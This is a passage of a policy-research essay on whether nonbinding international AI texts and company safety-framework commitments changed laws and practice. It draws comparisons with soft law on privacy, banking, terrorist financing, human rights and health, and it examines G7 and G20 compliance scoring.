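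Other changes suggest that law is becoming more important. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) still names Seoul as its origin, but the February 2026 version adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, so it now covers all four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice. TensorFeed, an AI news site, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep two documents, a voluntary policy they can revise when they like and a separate framework for complying with the law. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. A company can revise its compliance framework too, but SB 53 requires it to publish the new version with a justification. This requirement resembles what Seoul asked for, except that companies can be penalized for violating it.

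### The wording, the deadline or expected regulation?

The Seoul text's wording about risk probably had little effect. It was mild, and companies that published frameworks disagreed about which dangers to include. The wording about obligations mattered more because companies had promised a particular kind of document, so anyone could check whether it existed, and METR and the Midas Project both checked.

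The deadline seems to have mattered most. The number of published frameworks rose from three to 12 by March 2025, then did not rise for the rest of the year. If companies had been responding mainly to growing concern about AI, or to one another, a few more frameworks should have appeared after the summit, as models became more capable.

xAI's behaviour is a small natural experiment. xAI (2025) dated its first draft 10 February, the opening day of the Paris summit. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", which suggests that the company wanted to have something to show on the day. It promised an updated version within three months. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that it missed that date, and xAI published the next version on 20 August. The same company thus met a deadline it shared with its competitors, with governments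 watching, and missed one it had set for itself by more than three months.

Companies were also slow to keep an earlier promise that had no public deadline. At Bletchley, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the British institute this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The comparison is imperfect, because handing over an unreleased model is a much greater burden on a company than publishing a document.

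The main rival explanation is that companies published frameworks because they expected regulation. By the time of the Seoul summit, the EU had approved its AI Act, and California's legislature was debating SB 1047, which would have required a written safety protocol. Large companies could see that they would soon need something like a framework. But this does not explain why so many published in February 2025, after Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and six months before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. Nor does it explain why Mistral, a French company with good reason to prepare for the AI Act, published no framework that year.

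For the largest American companies, the Seoul summit mainly changed when they adopted frameworks. Microsoft and Amazon would have needed some kind of framework for the EU from August 2025, or for California from January 2026, so the summit probably brought theirs forward by six months to a year. The effect may have been larger for companies such as Naver and G42, which were less exposed to either law.

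Regulation better explains what companies have written since. xAI published another version of its framework on 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect, and renamed it a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", which is close to the term used in that law. In June 2026 xAI revised it again, using terminology that it attributes in a footnote to the EU's Code of Practice.

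## What does research on nonbinding rules in other fields find?

The oldest of the AI texts dates from 2019, so nobody can yet observe its effects over decades. Governments have used nonbinding rules on privacy, banking, terrorist financing, human rights and health for much longer. Some of those rules changed laws in dozens of countries, while others changed very little, and alarming language contributed little to the successes.

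In an influential account of why governments choose soft law, the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal describe international agreements along three dimensions. Obligation is how firmly an agreement binds the parties, precision is how exactly it specifies what they must do, and delegation is how much authority it gives a third party to interpret the rules, settle disputes or fill in details. A treaty with exact rules and its own court is high on all three. An agreement becomes softer as it weakens on any of them, so Abbott and Snidal's definition of "soft law" is broader than the usual one and includes binding treaties with vague rules.

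In their view, soft law is often a sensible choice and not just a failed treaty. It is easier to agree on, and it lets governments give up less sovereignty and compromise with others whose interests differ. It also suits governments that are uncertain, because they can avoid locking in a rule that may turn out badly. That uncertainty describes governments' position on AI in 2023 quite well. However, soft law is less credible, because a government loses less by breaking a nonbinding promise than a binding one.

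The three dimensions can vary independently. All of the AI texts are low on obligation, but the OECD's definition of an AI system is fairly precise, while the Bletchley Declaration's promise to act "as appropriate" is very imprecise. Evidence from other fields suggests that precision and outside checking can partly make up for the lack of a legal duty.

### Privacy: a template for governments that wanted a law

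In September 1980, the OECD adopted guidelines on privacy in the same nonbinding form it later used for its AI Principles. The privacy guidelines contain eight principles for handling personal data. For example, organisations should say why they are collecting data, keep it secure, and let people see and challenge the data held about them.

Several legislatures openly used the OECD's privacy guidelines as a template. The preamble to Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 cites the OECD's recommendation, and New Zealand's Act of 1993 names it in its statement of purpose. Canada's 2000 privacy law for private companies includes a national code whose drafters had built on the guidelines. This evidence of influence is at least as strong as the evidence that the Council of Europe took its definition of AI from the OECD.

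The evidence that the guidelines caused any country to legislate is weaker. Sweden, West Germany and France had passed data protection laws before 1980, and an American government report had set out similar principles in 1973. The Australian judge Michael Kirby chaired both the OECD's expert group and his country's law reform commission, which had been studying privacy since 1976 and recommended a law in 1983. Australian officials were already considering a law, and the guidelines gave them a text for it. The United States also endorsed the guidelines, but Congress passed no general privacy law for companies in the following decades.

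Well over 100 countries eventually adopted privacy laws, probably more because of the EU than the OECD. From 1998, EU rules restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, so governments whose companies wanted to handle European data had a commercial reason to legislate.

### Banking: wide adoption without a penalty

In the 1988 Basel Accord, bank supervisors from a dozen rich countries agreed that internationally active banks should hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is the owners' money and similar funds that absorb a bank's losses. By the late 1990s, more than 100 countries had implemented the accord. Quillin notes that this happened without an enforcement mechanism or any systematic political effort to spread the standard.

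To find out why, *Compliance and International Soft Law* (Ho, 2002) compared the economies and political institutions of 107 countries. Market forces explained part of the pattern, which Ho takes as support for the idea that international law works through reputation. A country that ignores the standard may look like a riskier place to lend. Democracies were more likely to implement the Accord, one of the study's most robust results. There was also some evidence that corruption and divided government made implementation less likely.

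Ho also found that countries that had been through a banking crisis were less likely to comply. This suggests that even a warning as clear as a banking crisis does not by itself lead governments to adopt the international rule meant to prevent another. However, a crisis leaves banks short of capital, and those banks would have found the 8 percent rule hardest to meet.

Chey (2007), in *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?*, disputes the market explanation using the cases of South Korea and Taiwan, neither of which had helped to write the Accord. Counting the countries that adopted the rule also overstates how much banks changed, because a regulator can help its banks satisfy the letter of a rule while avoiding its purpose. Japan formally complied for most of the period from 1988 to 2003, but in 1998 it let banks value their shareholdings at the price they had paid instead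 of the lower market price, which made weak banks look better capitalised than they were. A company that publishes an AI safety framework with vague thresholds can similarly meet the letter of a commitment but avoid its purpose.

### Terrorist financing: what a public list added

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which has 39 members, sets nonbinding standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its history is a useful comparison because it demanded laws against terrorist financing for years before it introduced its current system for listing countries that don't meet its standards. It had published earlier lists since 2000, and the first had mixed results.

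After the 11 September 2001 attacks, FATF recommended that every country make terrorist financing a crime. The UN Security Council had just imposed a similar duty in a binding resolution. Many governments passed laws with large gaps in response. In a talk published by the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse said that about 20 countries had strong laws in 2009. FATF began its current list in February 2010, and about six years later more than 100 countries had strong laws.

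FATF's evaluators grade each country on its compliance with the standards. A country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for listing and has some time to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, FATF names it publicly and describes the problems it must fix. Most listed countries appear under a mild heading about improving compliance and face no sanctions.

Morse found that five years after listing, almost all of the listed countries had a strong law, but only about a quarter of the unlisted ones did. Selection would tend to narrow this gap, because FATF listed governments that had done too little. In 2009, none of the countries it went on to list had a strong law, compared with about 20 percent of those it never listed.

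The reason listing works is less certain. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that international banks treat the list as a sign of risk and move money away from listed countries, which makes payments slower and more expensive. Local banks, which do not usually ask for stricter regulation, then press their government for it so that FATF will remove the country from the list.

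*FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) re-examined the financial part of this argument. Morse's model of bank liabilities (mainly deposits and debt) dropped every observation that lacked a value for any control variable. This reduced the data from 3,288 observations to 656, and the number of listed countries from 47 to 10. When Case-Ruchala and Nance included all 47, the effect of listing on bank liabilities disappeared. This required leaving out the control variables, but removing them from the smaller sample had made little difference to the result. They also found no effect on cross-border portfolio investment. Later work found no effect on foreign direct investment or World Bank aid either, and suggested that banks have better information about individual clients than the list provides.

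More recent evidence favours Morse. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) looked for sudden changes in several sets of financial data when FATF announced a listing. They estimate that listing reduces banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, and that countries recover only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after leaving the list. They also cite research on payment messages between banks, which found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments. Listing probably does some financial harm, although estimates depend heavily on the data and method. Governments may also have changed their laws because they feared a larger loss than listing actually causes.

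The financial dispute does little to weaken the comparison of laws. But the list cannot have directly caused all of the new laws, because FATF listed only 47 countries between 2010 and 2015, and the number of countries with strong laws rose by at least 80. Some governments may have passed laws to stay off the list, and others for unrelated reasons.

FATF's standards are nonbinding, but much of the power of its list comes from binding domestic law. Banks pay attention to country risk because national regulators punish them for failing to check their customers. Morse reports that fines for such failures came to nearly $2 billion in 2021. No regulator fines a bank, insurer or cloud provider for doing business with a country that has ignored the OECD AI Principles.

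### Human rights: the closest test of wording

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948 as a nonbinding text. It names some rights and omits others, so researchers can test whether naming a right made it more likely to appear in later constitutions. Of all the cases in this section, this one bears most directly on whether a text's wording has an effect.

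*Getting to Rights* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Simmons, 2013) tracked 74 rights in constitutions written since 1789. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights contains 35 of them, while constitutions in force in 1948 contained 18 on average. The nine constitutions written in 1947 averaged 17.6 of these rights, and the six written in 1949 averaged 31.

Fifteen constitutions are too few to establish much, so Elkins and colleagues also built a model to predict how many of 350 constitutions written after 1948 would include each right. The model accounts for how common the right was in 1948 and how long it had existed. Rights named in the Declaration appeared 1.53 times as often as comparable rights that it omitted.

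This figure probably overstates the Declaration's influence, because some of the later spread would have happened without it. The rights it names were already spreading faster than the others before 1948. The model adjusts for how common a right was at that point, but not for how fast it was spreading. The Declaration's drafters had also borrowed from recent national constitutions, and the two most similar to it were Haiti's of 1946 and Iceland's of 1944.

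Two obscure rights are better evidence of the Declaration's influence. No constitution in force in 1948 recognised a right to enjoy the benefits of science or to the free development of one's personality, so the Declaration was not following an existing trend when it included them. The right to science appears in 10 percent of the constitutions written since then, and the right to free development in 22 percent. Some drafters may have taken the right to free development from West Germany's 1949 constitution instead, but the right to science is hard to explain without the Declaration.

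Constitutions rarely name the international texts they borrow from. According to Elkins and colleagues, only 43 of 655 constitutional systems refer to a specific international human rights text, and 35 of those do so vaguely in a preamble. An AI law that cites no international text may therefore still have borrowed from one.

A binding treaty had an additional effect. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted in 1966, turned many of the Declaration's rights into legal duties. Countries that had ratified it wrote constitutions that included a larger share of the Covenant's rights, by about 8 percentage points, after controlling for the period and their earlier constitutions. Selection does not seem to explain the difference, since the countries that later ratified were no closer to the treaty in 1965 than those that did not.

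A more specific duty may have a greater effect on national law, as the ban on torture illustrates. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights prohibited torture in 1948, but most constitutions still did not mention it in the early 1980s. A 1984 convention then required states to pass laws against torture. Of the 166 constitutions adopted after 1984, 137 explicitly ban torture, compared with 187 of the 552 adopted before 1984, although many of the earlier ones predate the Declaration.

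A right in a constitution may still make little difference to how a government behaves. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) examined government repression between 1976 and 1999, including murder, torture and detention without charge. They studied treaties, which are firmer promises than any in the AI texts. They argue that governments often ratified human rights treaties as "window dressing", and that some became more repressive afterwards because ratification gave them a respectable image to hide behind. Guatemala had ratified all six of the main treaties by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, by Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer, starts from the fact that very repressive states ratify at similar rates to others.

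Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also find that pressure from international civil society improved governments' practice. The treaties were useful to activists, who could quote the empty promises back at the governments that had made them. Watchdog groups did something similar with the Seoul commitments when they counted the AI companies that had published no safety framework.

Elkins and colleagues are more optimistic about government practice. They associate ratification with an improvement of about 0.05 in a country's civil liberties, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a full set of constitutional protections with a further 0.12. The two studies partly measure different things, because civil liberties include freedom of speech and assembly as well as freedom from state violence. A government might relax censorship while its police continue to torture prisoners. In both studies, international wording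 entered constitutions much more readily than it changed what governments did.

### Can an international endorsement win over voters?

International texts might also influence policy through public opinion. Linos (2011), in *Diffusion through Democracy*, argues that most accounts of how policies spread focus too much on elites exchanging ideas, when politicians also have to satisfy voters. Voters who can't judge a proposal may be reassured if other countries have tried it or an international body recommends it. A politician can then gain votes by copying a foreign model.

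Linos tested this with survey experiments on family policy, which compared the opinions of people who were told about a foreign model or an international recommendation with those of people who were not. Linos found that this information can shift voters' positions. Zaring (2013), in *Linos Book Symposium*, judged the case persuasive even for the United States, although Zaring thought the average American might find it implausible, since few voters care what Canada does.

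Experiments elsewhere had similar results, though the effect may depend on the organisation. In Spain, people became less opposed to spending cuts when they learned that an international institution required the cuts, according to *The effect of international actors on public support for government spending decisions*. The effect was stronger for the EU than for the IMF. In Japan, Kuzushima, Umeyama and colleagues (2024) found that leaders could reduce opposition to a tax increase by citing an international organisation's endorsement (*When International Organizations Help Domestic Leaders Avoid Blame for Unpopular Policies*). They argue that this depends on how people see the organisation.

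These results probably exaggerate what an AI declaration could do. In an experiment, everyone in the relevant group hears about the endorsement, whereas few voters will hear of the OECD AI Principles unless a politician mentions them. The Spanish respondents were also told that the cuts were required, and soft law cannot require anything. Voters also need a specific policy to support, but the Bletchley Declaration endorses cooperation and safety testing in general terms, so a legislator could not easily cite it as support for one bill over another. When California's legislators wanted an outside authority for SB 53, they cited a report that their own governor had commissioned.

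### Health: a principle that few people noticed

In May 2010, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers across borders. Rich countries had been hiring doctors and nurses from poor countries with severe shortages of them. The code discourages active recruitment from such countries and asks governments to report on how they have carried it out, but it sets no penalty for ignoring it.

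Soon after the code's adoption, Jennifer Edge and Steven Hoffman surveyed 42 people in government, business and civil society in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, four of the main recruiting countries. Of the respondents, 93 percent had seen no specific change in their work because of the code, and 60 percent thought their colleagues had not heard of it. Because the survey was small and early, it cannot rule out slower effects.

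One such effect came later in Britain, which had its own recruitment code before the WHO did. In 2021 Britain adopted the WHO's list of countries with severe shortages of health workers as its own list of places where employers should not actively recruit. A list of named countries was much easier for officials to use than the original principle. But nurses from listed countries such as Nigeria could still apply on their own initiative, and many kept doing so.

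The WHO had a more immediate effect when it declared COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Researchers who modelled when governments adopted their COVID policies found that the declaration led countries to adopt measures the WHO recommended, but not those it advised against. If governments had only been reacting to the spread of the disease, both kinds of policy might have spread faster. This is good evidence that an official warning can change policy, but this warning came with specific instructions during an emergency that governments could already see.

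### Which of these conditions do the AI texts meet?

Four conditions recur in the more successful cases. Someone outside the government monitors its actions, markets reward compliance or punish noncompliance, people in the country want the policy, and drafters have a text they can copy. No case needed all four. The privacy guidelines had little monitoring, and the Universal Declaration had no market pressure.

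| AI text | Outside monitoring | Market pressure | Domestic allies | Text ready to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Progress reports and a catalogue of policies, but no grades | Weak, from companies that want common definitions | Trade groups and some officials | Yes, the definition of an AI system |
| G7 Hiroshima Code | Companies describe their own practices | Weak | Mainly Japanese officials and companies | Yes, a list of risks and a set of actions |
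| UNESCO Recommendation | Assessments that governments agree to undergo | None | Officials and experts who take part | Little that suits a statute |
| General Assembly resolution and Global Digital Compact | A review of the Compact in 2027, but no grades | None | Few | Little |

The OECD and G7 texts clearly meet only the last condition, and the UN texts hardly meet any. The privacy and human rights cases are therefore better guides to what the AI texts can achieve than the terrorist financing case. They suggest that a good template will spread among governments already writing a law or a constitution, but they give much less reason to think that it will persuade a reluctant government to act.

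Monitoring is the condition governments could most easily add, but it requires a standard that a country can fail to meet. An assessor can check whether a bank holds 8 percent capital or whether a country has made terrorist financing a crime. Nobody could check whether a government had acted "as appropriate" on the risks of frontier AI. A requirement that developers report serious incidents to a public authority within a fixed number of days would be easy to check, even if the text never used the word "catastrophic".

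Market pressure is more likely to come from the EU than from nonbinding texts, as it did for privacy, because foreign companies must follow the AI Act to sell models there. Domestic allies already exist in some places, such as California, where advocacy groups sponsored the state's bills on catastrophic risk. Those groups relied mostly on scientists and company policies for support, so an international text would help them only if it added something those sources lacked.

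These cases probably make soft law look more effective than it usually is, because researchers study the Basel Accord and the Universal Declaration more than the many forgotten declarations. AI also presents an obstacle that FATF largely avoided, because most of the companies that develop frontier AI are in the United States and China, which have more power to ignore a list than almost any country FATF has listed. FATF's list put most of its pressure on small and middle-income economies that needed access to foreign banks. Germany, which FATF did not list, was much slower to adopt a comprehensive law on terrorist financing than some listed countries.

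## Do governments keep strongly worded summit promises more often?

Researchers who study whole agreements, such as the Basel Accord or the WHO's recruitment code, cannot easily separate the effect of the wording from the effects of an agreement's other features. The G7 and G20 Research Groups, networks of academics and students based at the University of Toronto, score governments on individual summit promises, which makes it possible to compare promises with firmer and weaker verbs. Governments in the G20, a group of large rich and developing economies, score modestly higher on promises with firmer verbs, but it is much less clear that the verbs are the reason.

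### How analysts score a promise

Both groups follow the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). Analysts first extract the commitments from the summit documents. A statement counts only if it is distinct, precise enough to measure, politically binding, about future action, and addressed to the group's own members. One sentence can contain several commitments. Under the manual, a pledge to cut dependence on imported energy "through conservation" and "the development of alternative energy sources" counts as two because it names two actions.

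Analysts also classify each commitment's verb as more or less binding. "Pledge", "promise" and "are determined to" count as more binding, and "support", "should" and "urge" as less. The distinction is sometimes fine, as in a list added to the manual in 2020 that has "support" among the weak verbs and "will support" among the strong ones. A different test, added to the manual in March 2026, is whether members promise to do more than before. Under this test, "adopt" and "implement" are strong, while "continue" and "sustain" are weak.

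A summit can produce well over 100 commitments, so the groups score only a selection. Each member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for work in progress and −1 for failure, usually based on what it did before the next summit. In the manual's worked example, seven of nine members score +1, one scores 0 and one scores −1, so the average is 6 divided by 9, or +0.67. Analysts convert this to a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100, which gives 83.5 percent.

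This percentage gives credit for partial compliance, so it can be higher than the share of promises that governments fully kept. If every member did half of what it promised, the score would be 50 percent even though no member had kept its promise. The G20's average score was 71 percent in the first decade or so of its summits, but by a later count its members had fully met only 54 percent of their commitments.

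### What firmer verbs and dates go with

In *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, Kirton and Rapson analysed 5,407 compliance scores for 277 commitments made at G20 summits from 2008 to 2018. They controlled for the year and the size and wealth of each economy. Rapson and Kirton used more data in *AI for Global Governance* (2024), covering the G20 up to 2021 and the G7 back to 1975. The table shows the main results.

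| Feature of the promise or summit | G20, first study (points on a scale from 0 to 100) | G20, 2024 model (relative change) | G7, 2024 model (relative change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More binding verb | +12.33 | +37% | not plotted |
| Specific date | −15.12 | −40% | not plotted |
| Ministers' meeting on the same subject | +4.4 | not plotted | not plotted |
| Ministers' meeting before the summit | not tested | +55% | +30% |
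| Mention of democracy or human rights | not tested | not plotted | +105% |

The two G20 columns measure different things. In the first study, a work in progress counts as 50 percent, so a government that moves up one step on the three-point scale gains 50 points. A gain of 12.33 points is equivalent to about 25 in every 100 governments moving up one step.

The 37 percent in the 2024 model is a relative change in the chance of compliance, not a rise of 37 percentage points. The charts describe it as an effect on probability, but one bar for the G7 reaches +166 percent, and a probability near the G7's 62 percent rate of fully met commitments could not rise that much without passing 100 percent. The bars probably show changes in odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which this kind of regression normally produces. If a government has a 54 percent chance of keeping a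 weakly worded promise, the odds are 54 to 46, or 1.17. Raising them by 37 percent gives 1.61, or a chance of about 62 percent. On this reading, a firmer verb raises the chance of compliance by about eight percentage points, a useful but modest gain.

Rapson and Kirton's data included the strength of the language, but they do not plot it for the G7 or explain the omission. The most likely reason is that the effect was too small or uncertain to report. So in both studies, the result for verbs is essentially about the G20.

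The result for dates seems to conflict with what happened after the Seoul commitments, where a public deadline was probably the main reason companies published their safety frameworks. Kirton and Rapson argue that a date makes a promise harder to keep. The scoring method may also contribute. When leaders promise something within five years, the manual generally expects a fifth of it in the first year, so a government that planned to do most of the work later can fail the first assessment and still keep its promise. In *Comparing G7/8, G20 and BRICS Compliance*, Bracht and Nguyen (2018) found lower G20 compliance with multi-year timetables but no clear effect of single-year ones. This fits the scoring explanation, although they had only 59 usable observations. These findings are not a good reason to leave dates out of an AI agreement, especially if the promise is to publish a document that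 outsiders can look for on the day.

Together, all the variables in Kirton and Rapson's study explained about 7 percent of the variation in scores. On a similar measure, the 2024 models explained 8.3 percent for the G20 and 7.3 percent for the G7. Cormier (2018), in *Explaining G8 Compliance*, tested features such as hosting the summit and holding ministers' meetings on 2,764 scores from the G8 (the G7 with Russia). These features explained less than half of one percent of the variation. The models leave out whatever mostly determines whether governments keep their promises, and Kirton and Rapson accept that it may be largely outside the G20's control.

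The first study's result for verbs may also be less certain than it looks. The 5,407 scores come from only 277 commitments, so each commitment's verb is counted about 20 times. If one firmly worded promise happened to be popular everywhere, it would add about 20 good scores to the evidence for firm verbs. Kirton and Rapson do not mention adjusting for this.

### The G7's promises on AI

Fewer of the G7's AI commitments dealt with risk in 2025 than in 2018. In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) counts 24 AI commitments at the 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada, of which 21 dealt with risks. At the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, also in Canada, the leaders' statement on AI contained 47 commitments, and only eight recognised any risk. (Kirton also gives the total as 49, but the accompanying figure of 17 percent fits 47.) All the G7 members had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration between the two summits,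 so its warning of catastrophe did not keep risk prominent in their later commitments.

The "risk" category in this count is very broad. The Charlevoix commitments in it cover privacy, digital security, harmful stereotypes and retraining for workers. One is a promise to "provide guidance on human intervention in AI decision-making processes", which is the closest any of them comes to the control of AI systems. One of the eight from Kananaskis is a promise to help smaller companies adopt AI that respects personal data and intellectual property. Neither list mentions catastrophe or loss of control.

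Kirton reports that G7 members' compliance averages 92 percent on AI, compared with 78 percent on all subjects since the summits began, and concludes that "what G7 leaders promise together at their summits, their governments then do back home". But the 92 percent figure averages four scored commitments, one each from 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023. The table adds three later commitments from the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) and the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026).

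| Summit | Scored AI promise | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | "commit to" promote workforce development and retraining | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | "will continue to explore ways" to advance work on AI and share research | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | "will aim to rally all partners" around an open, human-centred approach | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | "task relevant ministers" to set up the Hiroshima process by the end of the year | 100% |
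| Apulia, 2024 | "will work to ensure" that AI fosters equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | "sustain investments" in programmes to help smaller companies adopt AI | 88% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | "adopt AI" to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 88% |

With all seven, the average is still about 91 percent. But the comparison with 78 percent is misleading, because that average goes back to 1975 and includes some years with very low scores. The few promises that analysts scored from the 1982 to 1988 summits averaged 43 percent, according to *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton 2026). Recent scores have been high on every subject. All scored promises averaged 90 percent for 2021, 96 percent for 2023 and 92 percent for 2024, so the AI promises from those summits did only two to four points better than the rest. The gap for 2025 was eight points.

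The advantage disappears in a broader sample. *G7 France* (2026) puts average compliance with 22 commitments on AI and digital technology at 74 percent, slightly below the average for all subjects. That figure may be slightly low, because the same chapter reports that the lowest score for any summit was 72 percent and that several summits scored much higher. Even so, there is no good evidence that G7 governments keep their promises on AI more reliably than those on other subjects.

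The seven AI promises do not suggest that firmer verbs help, either. The promise worded "will continue to explore ways" scored 100 percent, though that is about as weak as a promise can be. In the manual's newer classification, "sustain" is weak and "adopt" is strong, but the two Kananaskis promises with these verbs received the same score. Seven cases are far too few to contradict the G20 results, but they are a reminder that the firmness of the verb matters less than the action promised.

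These scores contain even less about AI risk. Analysts chose 20 of the 148 Kananaskis commitments, and none concerned the risks of AI. The omission was probably not deliberate, since few of the 148 dealt with those risks. Under the manual, analysts should choose commitments that reflect a summit's main themes, then consider whether members could comply within a year and whether reliable information would be available. A promise to reduce a rare but severe danger would do badly on the last two criteria.

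### Do the verbs cause the compliance?

Kirton and Rapson suggest that firmer language "could foster a shared sense of urgency". They warn that their results may not be causal, but then recommend firm language and say the results confirm that it has an effect. The warning is better supported than the recommendation.

The main problem is the selection effect. A leader whose parliament has already approved the money can "pledge" it, whereas one who expects domestic opposition will prefer to "support" the idea. Firm verbs would then predict compliance even if everyone ignored them afterwards. Controlling for national income does not solve this, because two equally rich governments can be at very different stages of preparing a policy.

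The scores were also not designed to detect causes. The manual states that "strict causality" between a promise and the action is "not required", so a government that fulfils a commitment by chance can still get credit. Actions from before the summit generally do not count, but a member that had already done everything the promise required gets full marks if it does not reverse course. A government could therefore score +1 for promising to sign a treaty it had signed years earlier.

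Easy promises are another possible explanation. Burton (2016), in *Do Ambitious G7 Commitments Secure Less Compliance?*, rated 108 G7 commitments by whether they specified an action, a result, both or neither. Governments complied less with commitments that were more ambitious by this measure, with a correlation of −0.78. That seems implausibly strong, because ambition alone would then explain about 61 percent of the variation, while models with many more variables explain 7 or 8 percent. The figure may instead describe the averages for six summits, which Burton also compared. But the direction fits Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow treaties.

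Kirton (2026), in *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance*, judges ambition by the verb and reaches the opposite conclusion. Among 21 scored promises from 1996, the firmly worded ones averaged 78 percent compliance and the others 60. The reported gap for 2025 is much larger, 78 percent against 35, but according to the manual, most of it arises because Kirton halved the scores of the weakly worded promises, as a penalty for low ambition, before combining them with the rest. Without the penalty, those promises average about 70 percent, which reduces the gap to about eight points. The 70 percent figure is also consistent with the overall score of 75 percent for that stage of the assessment.

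Burton and Kirton could both be right about the direction of the relationship, because Burton looked at what promises contained and Kirton looked at their verbs. Leaders may use their firmest verbs for fairly easy actions, as when governments at Bletchley "resolved" to cooperate.

Analysts also tend to score activity more than effect. In Rudolph and MacKellar's report, members earned full marks on the 2024 promise about equal opportunities at work if they took at least four "strong actions", such as funding research on how AI will change work or setting up training programmes. Seven of the eight members qualified, and France received partial credit. The scoring did not require a check on whether opportunities had become more equal. This method may favour promises with firm verbs, since a promise to launch or establish something leads to an announcement that analysts can find. The method would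 be seriously weak for judging promises about AI safety, because a government could hold four conferences on dangerous models without making any model safer.

Firm verbs probably indicate which promises governments already intend to keep, and they may also add some pressure to keep them. A better test would use promises whose verbs changed late in the negotiations, after each government had settled its plans. If governments did more when "support" was changed to "will" at that stage, the verb would be a plausible cause.

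### The scores do not test warnings

All of these results concern the wording of obligations. Neither of Kirton and Rapson's studies records how a text describes danger, so they provide no direct evidence on whether naming a catastrophe makes governments do more. The closest result is that G7 members were more likely to keep promises that mentioned democracy or human rights. Words other than verbs can therefore be associated with better compliance, but such a mention may only mark a kind of promise that G7 governments find easy to keep.

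The method excludes pure warnings. Analysts following the manual would not extract the Bletchley Declaration's sentence about "catastrophic" harm, because it describes a danger without committing governments to any action. They would extract a promise to make developers report serious incidents.

Researchers could test the effect of risk wording using promises the groups have already scored. They would need to classify how starkly each text describes the danger, perhaps starting with texts on climate change and pandemics. They would also need to compare promises that ask for similar actions. AI will provide few new cases for now. Kirton counts 172 commitments at the Evian summit in June 2026 and none on AI apart from ten on children's safety online. The leaders did give finance ministers some tasks on AI, which Kirton presumably counted under economic growth.

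## Would stronger wording about catastrophe have mattered?

Nobody has measured whether naming a catastrophe makes governments do more, so any claim that stronger wording would have mattered depends on a hypothetical, which needs to be exact. Suppose the OECD AI Principles, the G7's Hiroshima Code, the General Assembly's resolution of March 2024 and the Global Digital Compact had each contained one more sentence: "Advanced AI systems could escape human control or kill people on a mass scale." The rest of the wording, the governments adopting each text and the adoption dates all stay the same. The added sentence contains no duty or figure and doesn't make anyone responsible for dealing with the danger.

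The effect of stronger wording can only be inferred, but the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries agreed that AI might do "catastrophic" harm, is a rough guide. Negotiators had already cut the British draft's warning that AI systems might try to reduce human control, and legislators borrow from the OECD much more often than from summit declarations. Bletchley's weak record therefore does not settle whether the imagined sentence, which would have been blunter and in texts that drafters use, would have mattered.

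### Text to copy and grounds to act

Stronger wording might have mattered, because drafters readily copied the wording they had. EU officials included seven of the G7's risks in Recital 110 of the AI Act, and legislators on several continents reused the OECD's definition of an AI system. They might also have copied a sentence about mass deaths. Officials who were already worried could have shown a sceptical minister that the government had signed a text containing that sentence.

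British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has come closest to defending this view in public. In November 2026 he proposed four principles for AI, under the general rule that humans must always keep control of it. He told MPs that the principles would start a conversation about "global guardrails", "because then we are all talking the same language" (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham was arguing for shared principles more than for a warning, but his general rule is close to the first half of the imagined sentence.

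The table gives the most likely effect on each main policy. All entries are inferences from how each policy came about.

| Policy | Likely effect of the added sentence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A phrase in Recital 110 | Drafters copied the G7 list, but negotiators had already drafted the duty to assess systemic risks |
| California's SB 53 | At most a citation in the findings | The definition of catastrophic risk came from American sources |
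| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Probably none | Legislators used the OECD's definition, and the computing threshold came from elsewhere |
| British and American institutes | None | Both governments had made their decisions for other reasons |
| Japan's institute | Perhaps a section on loss of control in its evaluation guide | The guide rests on guidelines that incorporate the Hiroshima Code |
| Company safety frameworks | Perhaps a few that covered loss of control sooner | Companies chose for themselves which severe risks to cover |

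Even the EU entry is uncertain. Recital 110's drafters could have used the word "catastrophic" from the Bletchley Declaration, but they left it out. If they had included the new sentence, the European Commission would have had a slightly better argument against a developer who refused to assess whether a model could escape control. But signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must already assess that risk.

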